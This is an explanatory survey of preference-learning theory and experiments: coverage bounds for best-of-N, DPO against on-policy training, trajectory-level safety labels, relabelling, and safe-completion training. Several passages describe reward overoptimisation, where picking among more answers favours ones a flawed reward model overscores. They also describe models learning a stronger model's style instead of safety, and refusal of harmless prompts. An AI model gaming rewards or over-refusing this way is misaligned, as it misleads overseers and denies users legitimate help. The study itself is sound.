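Choosing among N answers lets a designer apply a new criterion without retraining the model that writes them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on every method of this kind. They measure coverage by averaging the ratio over the target model's answers instead of taking its maximum:

$$C(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

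where π_ref is the model that writes the answers. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over those answers. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem with coverage no worse than C on which the method's average reward falls short of the target's by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The painkiller example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical error is 0.01. Only one answer in a thousand is careful, so the reward model could be off by 0.32 on every careful answer, score all the others perfectly, and still have this mean squared error. The theorem's minimum loss for C = 1,000 is about 0.08, eight times the typical error.

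Generating more answers helps only up to a point. A hundred attempts include a careful answer about 10% of the time, and 3,000 include one about 95% of the time. But a larger sample is also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues prove that the usual method eventually gets worse as the number of answers grows, and in their tests on school mathematics problems its accuracy rose and then fell. Their method uses pessimism to prevent this decline, but the lower bound still applies to it.

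### When the reward class changes the coverage

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a generalised coefficient that depends on which rewards the learner considers possible, as well as on the target and the log. It is the smallest C for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]$$

for every candidate reward. Here Δ is the gap between the candidate and the true reward, after subtracting from each its average over the logged answers to that prompt.

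Suppose 10% of the logged answers contain an insult and all of them state a dose, while the target model almost never does either. If the candidate rewards differ only in how heavily they penalise insults, C is about 0.11, even if none of the target's exact answers is in the log. Unlike the ratio of frequencies, C can be below 1. Now suppose the learner must also find out whether stating a dose is bad. Two rewards that differ only on this point have no gap on any logged answer, because every one states a dose, but they do differ on the target's answers. C is then infinite, although the log and the target have not changed.

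With n comparisons, *Beyond RLHF* proves that maximum-likelihood training very probably gives a model π̂ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\lesssim \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate models, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ sets how strongly preferences follow the target's probabilities. Old comparisons can therefore be enough for a new criterion if the logged answers vary in the respects that the criterion cares about.

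### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In its basic form, the comparisons are fixed before training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that such methods need global coverage to reach the best policy, whereas partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that also samples answers from the current model. DPO does not explicitly penalise leaving the reference model's range, so it can raise the probability of answers that the reference model would never write. Pessimistic versions, such as the one in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), discourage answers that are rare in the data, which may include the careful ones.

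On-policy preference learning collects new comparisons during training. The current model writes pairs of answers, a labeller compares them, the developer updates the model, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare the two approaches for models whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. To bring the parameters within ε of the target's, the number of comparisons needed is of order

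$$\text{fixed: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{on-policy: }\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900, leaving out constants. Each update brings the model closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative.

Both approaches need about C comparisons before they learn much, so a model that never writes careful answers gains little from generating more answers. Kim and colleagues also show that well-designed fixed data can help. If half of each batch comes from a sample chosen in advance to vary in every feature, two rounds are enough and the dependence on C disappears.

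Long conversations add a further difficulty. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that comparisons between whole trajectories of H steps can support a policy whose loss is of order H²√(C/n), if the objective is a sum of rewards. But a safety team may count a conversation as safe only if every turn is safe. If the labels then record only whether the whole trajectory succeeded, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when the coefficient C is small. For example, if each answer in a 20-turn conversation has an independent 50% chance of being safe, only about one conversation in a million is safe throughout. Almost every conversation is then labelled "unsafe", and the labels don't identify which turns were unsafe.

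### Experiments with fixed and fresh answers

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model, corrected for length. This win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over fixed data, and to 45.4% after three rounds with fresh data. On a summarisation task with the smaller Pythia-1.4B, fixed data stopped helping after the first pass, while fresh data led to steady gains over five rounds.

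Fresh answers do not always win. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave several models one round of training with each kind of data and scored them on the same benchmark:

| Model | Before training | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
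| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

They think this is because a weak model seldom writes good answers, so it learns more from varied answers by other models. Once it has improved, the quality of the answers matters more. Zephyr scored 20.8 after a first round of training on fixed data. A second round raised its score to 33.3 with its own fresh answers, but only to 23.8 with more fixed ones. Using Llama-3's answers in the second round raised it to 29.3, so much of the gain came from better answers and not from Zephyr having written them.

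Sun and colleagues also propose a test that takes little compute. The developer compares the model's own answers with those in the fixed dataset, using the same preference model that supplies the labels, and trains on whichever kind wins more often. For a new safety rule, the preference model would have to apply that rule. Otherwise, the test can favour fluent answers that break the rule.

These scores measure general quality. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested safety as well, comparing ways of building fixed preference data for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method made little difference on general tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, every method averaged between 0.56 and 0.58. The study then applied the same methods to 10,000 safety prompts and measured how often the trained models gave fully harmful answers to a standard set of attack prompts. Models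 were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers ranked by a reward model, and least safe when the preferred answer came from a stronger model and the rejected one was their own.

Training on those mixed pairs reduced the error almost to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise the stronger model's style, which let them tell the two answers apart without understanding safety. A stronger model can therefore supply the missing careful answers, but training on them can teach style instead of safety. The models' own answers may have worked well partly because each model had first trained on 50,000 safety examples, so it could already write safe answers.

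### New labels for old answers

Relabelling is easiest when the dataset keeps the judgements behind each label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) have a language model record a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for explicit steps and whether the answer refuses. Eight written rules turn these into one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, and the answer with the higher verdict is preferred. If a firm changes a rule or the order of the verdicts, it can recompute every label without running the language model again.

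Training on 465 such pairs lowered refusals from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Refusals of toxic prompts also fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%. These are averages over five runs.

The quality of the labels depends on the recorded attributes. Of 200 prompts that people had also annotated, the language model failed to produce usable attributes for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm, so the missing labels were concentrated in one of the most serious categories. Two answers with the same verdict also produce no comparison, so a prompt whose logged answers are all harmful adds nothing to the training data.

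The attributes show whether an answer contains substantive information, but not whether that information is dangerous. A firm could not use them to apply a policy that allows general information and forbids detailed instructions. OpenAI adopted such a policy for GPT-5.

### New answers to old prompts

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its refusal policy. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing and complied fully with the rest. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about how car thieves work may now get a broad overview, but no usable instructions.

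New labels alone would probably not have been enough, because a model trained to comply or refuse writes few answers in between. The developers therefore produced new ones:

1. Put the written policy in front of a safety-related prompt, and tell a reasoning model to consult it and then answer directly, give limited general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives.
2. Have a second model, which also sees the policy, discard unsafe answers.
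3. Train on the original prompt and the new answer, including its reasoning, but leave out the policy text.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, scoring each new answer for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and rewarding the product h·s.

A clearly dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. But a borderline answer can still earn more than a fully safe one, because h = 1 and s = 0.8 give a product of 0.8, while h = 0.7 and s = 1 give 0.7. Separate scores would also let a designer set a minimum for s instead.

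To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their type of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about wrongdoing, and generated four answers to each. The new method made answers safer when a prompt's purpose could be harmless or harmful, and answers were about as safe under both types of training when the purpose was clearly malicious. The new method also made the model more helpful and its remaining failures less severe.

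Measuring severity separately matters because a simple failure rate gives equal weight to a minor lapse and detailed help with a biological weapon. But catastrophic answers are as hard to rule out as rare injuries. Finding none in a test of 9,000 independently drawn prompts would still be consistent with a rate of one in 3,000. Generating four answers to each prompt would improve on this by less than a factor of four, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.
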